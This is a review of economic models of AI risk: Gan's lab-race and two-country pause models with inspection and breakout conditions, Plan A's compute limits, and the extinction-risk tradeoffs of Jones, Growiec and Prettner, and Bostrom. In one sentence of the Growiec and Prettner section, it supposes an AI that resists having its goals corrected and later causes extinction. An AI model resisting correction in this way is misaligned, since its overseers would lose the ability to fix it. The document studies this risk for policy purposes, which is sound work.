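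An early pause has a wide margin for error. With the same A and w, the break-even value of m at the start is 0.0017, about 2% of the value Gan uses. But he chose m so that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgment about a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The model is therefore not independent evidence that a pause would work so well.

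If safety research achieves nothing, slower development can do harm. In that case, a constant limit on capability research that stretches the takeoff in Gan's scenario to 30 months raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A pause can still help, because computing power keeps growing while the lab waits, and the lab later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points, but one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. This result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If hazard rises more than proportionally, the faster development after the pause could add risk.

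### The hurdle for one more month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing through the same takeoff. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The winner gets half of the industry's final value as a prize, and the labs share the rest equally. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff and always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety.

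Gan calculates a "hurdle", the amount of cumulative hazard a month of delay must remove before a lab accepts the delay. A hurdle of 1% means 0.01 of cumulative hazard. Under a common rule, all labs wait together, so none falls behind. They lose only from discounting at 3% a year, which makes the hurdle 0.25% a month. A lab that waits alone also lowers its chance of winning, so it loses another 2.5%, and it removes only a third as much hazard as if all three labs had waited. Its hurdle is therefore 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%), or about 8.3%.

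For any number of labs N, the racing hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much each month of head start improves the odds. Gan sets κ at 0.075.

| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
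| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an input, because Gan picked κ so that three racing labs would choose the 50% share he had assumed. The 8.3% hurdle shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but does not measure how strong it is.

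The common rule almost stops capability research. Discounting over the extra 51 months reduces the labs' final value by about 12%, but their chance of surviving to collect it rises from 25% to 94%. The rule would maximize the labs' joint payoff. That payoff excludes what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so it leaves out most of D and most of V in the ledger.

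The 12-month limit in the last row matters most for an international agreement. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, it represents the time a foreign rival would need to catch up if the leading country stopped. With this limit, the common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe by 28 points instead of 69. The other 41 points roughly indicate what an agreement with the rival could add, if it made the longer delay possible and the rival's own systems posed no extra danger. Gan models the rival's choices separately, in a two-country game.

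### What one lab can achieve alone

If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule and its rivals are free to respond, the rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction only 27% as large as the common rule's. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab keeps if it loses.

The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is more encouraging about individual commitments. Its firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Competitors respond in the same direction in both models, but judging by Gan's numbers, the response may be far too small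 to replace a common rule. The commitment also has to be credible, because in Gan's model a lab that has slowed to the common pace would always gain by speeding up again.

Weaker competition would reduce the risk more. Cutting the prize from a half to a quarter of the industry's value, with κ unchanged, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If the prize did not depend on speed at all, the probability would be 12%. The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied would act on the same incentive.

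Complete openness could in principle replace the common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and any lab's research would increase the hazard at all of them. Each lab would then choose the same pace as under the common rule, without a treaty. Gan calls this an ideal case, because actual releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish.

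### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes four layers of oversight in the accord: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention the speed of development.

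In his model, the accord therefore does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. Making the four layers legally binding would not change this. The accord could still lower the risk if audits led labs to put more effort into safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, racing labs would respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4%.

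A cut of 21 points is still five times the break-even value in the example ledger. But the accord, as Gan describes it, does not require such an increase in safety work, and his model does not test whether auditing would cause it. He also notes that labs need not publish the audit results. Going by Fudenberg and Koh's argument, publishing them could help if the results let rivals see each other's progress before deployment.

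### Where the results fail or reverse

If safety research makes no progress, each month of delay adds danger in Gan's calibration, whatever the research share, so labs would not slow down, whether racing or following a common rule. Weak safety research also limits what a treaty can guarantee. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a regulator that guarantees both a hazard of at most about 1.6% a month per company and a delay of at most 12 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no rule can meet both limits. At 69%, a lab can meet them by spending the first year entirely on safety research, then developing AI at the original pace and using all its spare computing power for safety.

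If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three racing labs settle on a 50% research share. The danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so each month of waiting adds more exposure. With κ held at 0.075, Gan finds that labs in a nine-month takeoff race at the maximum 95% share, and the probability of catastrophe is 77%. A common rule would still reduce the probability to about 10%.

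The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. At 10%, a month of delay removes only 0.63% of cumulative hazard, less than the 0.75% that a racing lab would require even without a prize, so labs would go faster than Gan assumes. A common rule would still slow them down, because it requires a month of delay to remove only 0.25%, but the benefit would be smaller. In the nearest case he reports in full, the common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%.

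Gan's probability is conditional on the takeoff happening, so a better comparison than Ord's 10%, which appears to fall below the limit, is his 20% for the case in which someone develops human-level AI.

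## A model of a pause agreement between two rival countries

A rule covering all of one country's labs does not bind a foreign competitor, and in Gan's earlier papers that competitor limits the delay to 12 months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks whether two rival countries could agree to pause for longer, and calculates what each government can expect from signing, cheating or refusing to sign. Gan chose the value of each outcome for illustration, so the results are conditions that an agreement must meet, not a forecast.

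### Four outcomes and their values

One country leads in AI and the other is six months behind. At a review date, each government decides whether to pause or keep developing more capable AI. Safety research continues during a pause.

In the main example, each country values survival at 1 and control over the strategic advantages of AI at 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half of that control, so surviving is worth 1 + 2 = 3. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race.

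| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate: both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances while its rival waits | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Contested race: both advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wait: it pauses while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Of the 1.5 that each would gain from a joint pause, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from spending less on development.

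### Monitoring that deters but is still affordable

The response window is the time a country has to detect a breakout and act before it loses its position. Gan assumes that inspectors discover a breakout at random, at an average rate of m discoveries per month, so they discover it within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts development, and both end up in the contested race. The threat to restart is credible because racing is worth 1.0 to that country and waiting is worth only 0.6.

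Monitoring deters a breakout if cheating is worth no more, on average, than complying:

e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both countries to accept. Each pays 27 × m in advance, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating:

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if 0.383/w is at most 0.0556, which requires a response window w of at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

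At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so 0.032 findings per month are enough to deter cheating, but only weakly. A country would still have a 68% chance of escaping timely discovery if it cheated, and it complies only because the 32% chance of being caught in time makes cheating no better than cooperating. A government that would accept at most a 10% chance of missing a breakout would need 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either country would pay for in this example.

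Nor do the two conditions guarantee cooperation. If each government expects the other to cheat, both still race.

### Why the response window shrinks

The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which here means picking up ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own research. This is why it needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader that is only six months ahead. If its own research runs at a constant speed a, the gap is G and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, then

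catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

During a pause that both countries observe, G stays fixed, but a secret program could use all the chips installed since the pause began. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The follower's own research would therefore run twice as fast in a breakout starting in month 12 as in one starting when the pause began, and four times as fast in one starting in month 24.

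Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 in month 12 and 5.74 in month 24, though inspectors who looked only at the capability gap would see no change. Catch-up time reaches the critical window of 6.89 months in month 18.9, the last date at which both conditions can hold. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would leave each country with about 0.7, less than the 1.0 it expects from a race.

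### What changes the last date

| Change to the example | Months in which both conditions can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 0 to 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes one month | 0 to 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 0 to 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 0 to 10.9 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power but is six months behind | Never |
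| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 0 to 12.4 |
| Leader expects 45% of the control after a race | 0 to 25.7 |
| Leader expects 55% of the control after a race | 0 to 10.8 |
| Leader expects 60% of the control after a race | 0 to 2.9 |
| Agreement requires equal safety research | 0 to 25.5 |
| Risks come from the takeoff model, with a 75% baseline | 6.1 to 10.4 |
| Risks come from the takeoff model, with a 25% baseline | 0 to 0.1 |

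With cheap monitoring, the limit is month 31.8, because the example's pause lasts 36 months and a breakout started any later could not succeed before the pause ends.

Cheaper monitoring matters even more between similar countries. A follower with the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. Halving that cost shortens the critical window to 3.45 months, so an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. Building detection into AI chips is one way to make it faster. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), near-real-time verification might leave a cheating state only hours to complete a decisive action, if nobody compromises the verification.

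Unequal prospects can shorten or extend an agreement. In this example, the agreement's last date depends on the follower, because a breakout by the follower leaves less time to respond than one by the leader. If the leader expects 55% of the control, the follower gains less from cooperating, so it is more tempted to break out and less willing to pay for inspections. If the leader expects only 45%, the follower gains more, and the agreement can last longer.

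Equal safety research also makes the agreement last longer. The example otherwise assumes the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. Gan estimates a commitment to match the leader would lower the risk under a 36-month pause by about a third, and applies that cut to the game's 10% risk. This raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months.

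The last two rows replace the game's risks with those from Gan's takeoff model. With the 75% baseline, the probability of catastrophe if both countries race from the start is 80%. Racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is worse than waiting, so the leader would not carry out its threat to restart. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat credible. With the 25% baseline, the threat is credible immediately, but cooperation prevents too little harm to justify much monitoring. At half the monitoring cost, that agreement could last until month 5.3. In this model, governments can therefore fail to sustain a pause if they fear a race either too much or too little.

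### How much a pause lowers the risk

Gan also simulates pauses in which both countries comply. If both race at full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. A joint 12-month pause lowers it to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%.

The leader can achieve most of the benefit of the shorter pause without an agreement. If it pauses alone for 12 months, the probability is 29%, only two percentage points higher than with a joint pause. But if it pauses alone for longer, it will be behind when it restarts. A 24-month agreement lowers the probability by 22 percentage points more than the leader's best pause on its own.

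These figures are based on the assumption that the first country to complete the takeoff also ends the danger from its rival's AI, for example through a defensive intervention. If the follower's risk instead continues until it completes its own takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 79% with a 24-month joint pause and 99% with racing. The benefit of the pause then falls from 73 percentage points to 20.

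Spreading safety knowledge becomes much more important in that case. When the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the probability is 94%, but it would be 47% if the follower added half of the leader's safety progress to its own. An agreement to share safety research could prevent harm that a pause would only delay.

### When domestic limits increase global risk

A country that restrains only its own labs can make the world less safe. In Gan's model, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the probability of a catastrophe caused by the leader's AI from 75% to 65% when there is no foreign rival. If the follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global probability from 80% to 97%. Requiring researchers to use older AI models has a similar effect, raising the global probability to 87%.

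Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, when its systems are already dangerous. The follower then has time to develop equally capable systems with less safety knowledge. Rules that spread the delay over the whole takeoff do better. If the leader limits capability research to 5% of its computing power and uses 25% for safety, the global probability falls to 41%.

The common rule from the previous section would be too strict here. It allows labs to spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, so the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. With safety spending unchanged, the best constant share that keeps the leader ahead is 2.5%. That share leaves a 57% risk, compared with the 6% that Gan calculated without a foreign rival.

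The AI Futures Project argues that domestic limits would slow China too, because American companies would have less capable models. Gan's model already includes diffusion, and in it the risk ceiling still increases global risk. But the size of the effect is uncertain because Gan inferred the 81% diffusion share from assumed lag and catch-up times rather than from data.

A government can also try to slow its rival. Halving diffusion, for instance by improving security at the labs, would lengthen the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months and let the leader pause for longer. Together these effects would reduce global risk by about 11 points. Gan does not estimate what such measures would cost or assess whether they are feasible.

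### Assumptions behind the last date

Gan says that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence. If control is worth 5 instead of 4, his formulas give a critical window of 8.06 months and a last date of about month 14. If it is worth 3, they give 4.61 months and about month 30. If it is worth less than about 2.7, the threat to restart is no longer credible. Month 18.9 is therefore useful for comparing the rows of the table, but not very useful for predicting how long a real treaty would last.

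Inspectors in the model never raise false alarms, and both governments believe every finding. In practice, a mistaken finding could restart the race, or a cheating government could dismiss a correct one as a mistake. Gan acknowledges that these problems might make agreement harder. He also leaves out repeated renewals of the treaty, which could make agreement easier because cheating would put future cooperation at risk.

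The model's monitoring cost includes only resources, but political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the transparency needed for arms control can itself threaten a country's security. If each country judged revealing its secrets to be as costly as the inspections, the total cost would double, and no agreement could start.

The model's weakest assumption may be its definition of a successful breakout. In the game, the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it, even if the follower's lead is temporary. But in Gan's simulation, if the follower starts a secret program on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader still completes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. The breakout matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then, for example to coerce the leader.

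### A five-year pause and a cap on computing power

Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, includes a US–Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's main example, the last date comes less than a third of the way through a pause of that length. But the proposal differs from the example in several ways.

First, computing power would grow more slowly. Gan's assumption implies fourfold growth each year, while the Plan A figures quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* imply growth of 26% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040. On the other hand, the two countries would be more alike, because China would nearly catch up in computing power and companies would have to publish their algorithms. The table below applies Gan's equations to slower growth, with his other inputs unchanged. As before, a 12-month lead is decisive between equal countries.

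| Yearly growth in computing power | Last month, follower six months behind | Last month, equal countries |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 18.9 | 12.4 |
| Twofold | about 42 | about 22 |
| 58% | about 65 | about 32 |
| 26% | about 130 | about 60 |
| None | no limit | no limit |

Between equal countries, a 60-month pause holds only if growth is near the bottom of Plan A's range. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the pause hold until about month 48 with twofold growth and about month 69 with 58% growth.

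Plan A would also put nearly all chips in data centers that the other country can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret program using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. With a ten-year window, Gan's formula requires only about 0.003 findings per month, a tenth of the level in his example. But Gan's window ends when the follower overtakes a paused leader, while the AI Futures Project's ends when the secret program gains a decisive advantage.

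The ten-year estimate does not account for the possibility that a government seizes the inspected data centers. Forethought calculates that Plan A would multiply the world's computing power by about 100 by 2033 and by another 100 by 2040. Using the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power speeds up an AI takeoff about fivefold, it concludes that a takeoff in 2040 would be about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year might take a day. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some experiments take a fixed amount of time, however many chips are available. Gan also assumes a smaller speedup, with ten times the computing power making research only about 3.2 times as fast at a given level of capability.

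If a breakout took days, restarting development would be too slow a response, so Plan A places each country's data centers where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy a cheating rival's data centers, because the rival would probably retaliate in kind. The government might prefer to race, and a rival that expected this would not be deterred from cheating. Gan's condition for a credible threat applies here too, but destroying much of the economy would do far more harm than restarting AI development.

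In Gan's equations, capping computing power would keep the follower's catch-up time at about 15 months whenever it cheated, well above the critical window. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project suggests a version of the plan that relies mainly on such a cap and says it would be easier to enforce.

But better algorithms would speed up a secret program just as more chips would. If they doubled the productivity of research every year, the response window would shrink as fast as in Gan's example, even with no new chips. Algorithms also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, which is one reason Plan A restricts algorithms and lets computing power grow.

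A cap would also increase the cost of delay. Rodriguez and Cox say Plan A would let the economy double each year and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds of a trading system for computing power. With fewer chips, there would be less growth to share. Forethought adds that gaining capability through more computing power is probably safer than gaining it through new algorithms, because large models can reason in readable text. It nevertheless leans towards starting with a cap, because governments could add chips later but would be reluctant to destroy those they already had.

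## What economists say is worth paying to reduce extinction risk

Anyone judging a cap on computing power has to decide how much growth is worth giving up for safety. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth, and how much it should spend to lower that risk.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, imagines a planner who acts for the whole of society and can run a powerful AI for T years. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g and everyone faces an extinction hazard of δ a year. The planner chooses T to maximize

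e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of survival. The second is u, the well-being from each year of life at the consumption level survivors reach. Today's consumption is c₀, and death counts as zero well-being. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, so impatience does not affect the choice.

In Jones's model, AI raises economic growth but could cause human extinction. A planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the annual risk of extinction. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or six times annual consumption of about $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, and the planner never turns the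 AI on because a year of life is already worth more than five times consumption. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

How long it takes to reach that point depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At γ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Well-being today is therefore 6, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7.

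With a 1% hazard and γ = 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, but the chance of extinction is 33%. At γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. At γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

Jones notes that poorer people would accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. This could divide the parties to a treaty even if they agree about the danger. At γ = 2 and a hazard of 2%, the average American would never switch the AI on. By the same formula, people with half as much consumption would run it for more than five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction.

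### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, the planner chooses once between never using AI and using it at a one-time risk of extinction. If humanity survives, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. At γ = 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9%. Even an AI that delivered infinite consumption immediately would justify a risk of only 7.1%.

If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the highest acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. This is because extra years of life do not lose value in the way that extra consumption does. The planner discounts the future at 1% a year plus the death rate, so a constant stream of well-being is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of well-being. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Going from 50 to 67 would justify a 25% risk of extinction, and faster growth accounts for the rest of the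 29%.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too.

All these limits are higher than many people would accept because Jones assumes that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse.

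### What a year of delay costs

These limits come from comparing AI now with no AI ever, but most proposed agreements would only delay AI. Jones does not calculate the cost of a delay, so the last two columns of the table apply his formulas to a one-year delay of a perfectly safe AI. They show the loss per person in years of present consumption, including losses to people born later.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk, growth only | Highest acceptable risk, death rate also halved | Cost of one year's delay, growth only | Cost of one year's delay, death rate also halved |
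|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 57% | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 0.35 | 2.5 |

Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023. At γ = 2, delaying AI by a year therefore costs about $37,000 per person if AI brings only growth and about $165,000 if it also halves the death rate. Most of the larger figure comes from shorter lives, which are also the main harm from delay in Bostrom's calculation of how long a pause should last.

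The option of waiting can change whether a planner uses a risky AI immediately. Suppose γ is 2 and an AI that would halve the death rate carries a 10% risk of extinction. Jones's planner would use it immediately if the only alternative were never to use it, but would prefer a one-year pause if that cut the risk to 9.5% or less, or a five-year pause if that cut it to 7.6% or less.

### Pausing to make AI safer

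Tom Houlden (2024) extended Jones's first model so that the hazard falls while the planner waits. He also let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, which weakens the case for running AI. With γ close to 1, a 1% hazard and 10% growth, the optimal time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15.

Houlden then tested a six-month pause that lowers the yearly hazard from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, after which AI brings 30% growth. Depending on the inputs, the pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.27% or lowers it by around 0.4%. It helps only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%.

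A pause helps least when γ is high because a high γ makes the planner more cautious, and the planner in this model can switch the AI off again. By Jones's rule, a planner with γ = 2 would run this AI for about five years, and one with γ = 1 would run it for 80, so a pause has fewer dangerous years to make safer for the more cautious planner. If nobody could switch the AI off, which seems possible once an economy depends on it, a cautious society would gain more from waiting.

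Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause if the hazard falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, and got 5 or 13 years, depending on the case. In August 2025 he reported that an error had made his code miss the best solutions, so these lengths are unreliable. He says his corrected code finds pauses worthwhile for some inputs, but cautions against taking any of his results literally.

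### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks what protection is worth. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

A payment of $100,000 per person is more than a year's output in the United States, where GDP per person is about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, the country could spread the payment over that time, at $5,000 to $10,000 per person a year, which Jones puts at 5–10% of income. The estimate includes only people alive today.

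That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, but safety spending might remove only part of it. In Jones's main example, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. In his model, the optimal amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the effectiveness of spending from useless to almost perfect. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, typically because the risk was tiny or spending achieved little. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026) in an article for Stanford's business school.

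These shares look too high by Jones's own arithmetic. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, but he values eliminating the removable half of the risk at only 0.6 years of GDP. The equations in his January and March 2025 drafts appear to measure the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in ten-year periods, which would understate the cost of safety by a factor of ten.

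With both measured in years, the best spending in the main example is zero. It rises to about 2% of GDP a year if spending a year's GDP would remove 99% of the removable risk instead of half, and returns to 15.8% if the total risk is 10% instead of 1%. The abstract of the published chapter still says that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios, but after this correction, that much spending is justified only if the risk is higher or the measures are more effective than the main example assumes.

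Shulman and Thornley argue for more spending without relying on this model. Their package of measures passes an ordinary cost-benefit test and would cost at most about 1.3% of one year's American GDP. They argue that governments already use this test for other safety measures, and that applying it consistently would justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

### When the price is forgone growth

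Unlike a safety budget, an international pause doesn't fund researchers, even though countries give up economic growth for it. The pause lowers extinction risk only if someone uses the time to make AI safer, so governments might have to pay for research as well.

The cost of a pause also lasts longer than the cost of a safety programme. Once a safety programme ends, people can consume what they previously spent on it. But if AI would have raised growth from 2% to 10%, a one-year pause leaves consumption about 8% lower in every later year. The loss keeps growing in dollars, but it falls on people who are richer than people today and would miss the money less. At γ = 2, it therefore adds up to only 0.65 years of present consumption.

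A government can also decide how much to spend on safety, but nobody knows in advance what a pause would cost, because that depends on how much growth AI would have brought. Assumptions of faster growth make AI more attractive but also make a pause more expensive.

Jones sees a role for both approaches. He suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Gilson reports that Jones also imagines international agreements and institutions like those that control nuclear weapons. Jones adds that AI might be harder to contain if billions of people had access to it.

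### Why some limits are far stricter

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that society should tolerate much less risk than Jones concludes it should. They compare a world in which humans stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over the most important decisions and growth reaches 30%. The takeover may turn out well, but people cannot reverse it. In their main case, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%.

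If the takeover carries a one-off risk of immediate extinction, the planner accepts it only if that risk is below 0.28%. In another scenario, the immediate risk is 0.003%, but the AI may resist having its goals corrected and cause extinction 50 years later. The planner then accepts up to a 1.2% chance of such an AI. This limit is higher because, at a 3% discount rate, a loss 50 years away counts for about 22% as much as an immediate one.

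In a third scenario, the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption and the AI doesn't reduce it. Extinction is then certain in the long run, and the planner never accepts the takeover. If the hazard levels off, the planner accepts the takeover only if the hazard stays below about 0.009% a year.

These limits are so low mainly because, in the model, people today are already almost as well off as they could ever be. Growiec and Prettner assign zero value to life at subsistence consumption, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 1.5, this puts well-being at 99.5% of its maximum, so even enormous growth adds almost nothing to it.

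A year of life would also be worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million at Jones's consumption level of $40,000. Jones uses six years of consumption. Replacing 430 with six and keeping the model's other inputs raises the limit for immediate extinction from 0.28% to about 16%. Including any gain in life expectancy, which the model leaves out, would raise the limit further.

Their estimates of willingness to pay use γ = 1, at which a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, much closer to the usual figures. If a takeover would bring a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a 1% risk of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the share is 25%. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5%.

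Such large payments are possible because they come out of consumption that grows by 30% a year. By the same formulas, giving up 25% of consumption forever is as costly as delaying the takeover by about one year, and giving up 87.5% is as costly as a delay of about eight years. Pauses of these lengths would be worth the lost growth if they removed the risks entirely, but the planner would accept only shorter pauses if they removed just part of the risks.

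### Whether slower growth is safer

In Jones's models, only the use of AI creates extinction risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that stagnation can be dangerous too. As Jones summarizes their argument, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend enough on safety. Faster growth might then be safer because it shortens this period.

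Growiec and Prettner give the formula behind the argument:

hazard = constant × C^ε × x^β

C is consumption, x is the share of output that society consumes rather than devotes to safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the hazard. Growth raises C, which raises the hazard. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they devote a larger share to safety and x falls. Humanity can avoid eventual extinction only if x falls towards zero fast enough.

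Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.5% a year during a dangerous period that lasts 40 years. The total risk over the period is then 18%. If slower growth extends the period to 80 years, the total risk rises to 33%.

The argument is strongest against agreements that slow the whole economy while existing dangers continue. It applies to what Gan calls state hazard, the danger from technology already in use. It is weaker if the main danger comes from building more powerful AI, because a pause then postpones the danger instead of prolonging it. AI might also reduce other extinction risks, which would make delay more harmful. But Growiec and Prettner judge the risk from misaligned AI to be several orders of magnitude greater than the risks AI could remove.

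Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for slow adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). According to Jones, they show that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are irreversible. Houlden points out that a pause could also give people time to learn whether AI is dangerous.

A simple example shows how much it could be worth to learn whether AI is safe before using it. Suppose the world is worth 100 without AI and 105 with safe AI, and there is a 2% chance that AI would destroy everything. Using AI immediately has an expected value of 0.98 × 105 = 102.9, which is more than the 100 from never using it. But if a pause costs 1 and reveals whether the AI is safe, society can use it only if it is safe, which raises the expected value to 0.98 × 105 + 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 103.9. If the pause reveals nothing and makes the AI no safer, it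 lowers the expected value by 1.

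## Bostrom's calculation of how long a pause should last

The best length for a pause depends on how fast it makes AI safer and on how many people die while waiting for AI's benefits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) combines both in one calculation. Bostrom, a philosopher who co-authored the original race model, stressed in earlier work the future generations that extinction would prevent. In this paper he takes the person-affecting view and counts only people alive now.

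Bostrom compares launching superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities) to risky heart surgery. The operation may kill the patient immediately, but the patient will die of the disease without it. The disease stands for the deaths that already occur, about 170,000 every day.

### Launching now or never

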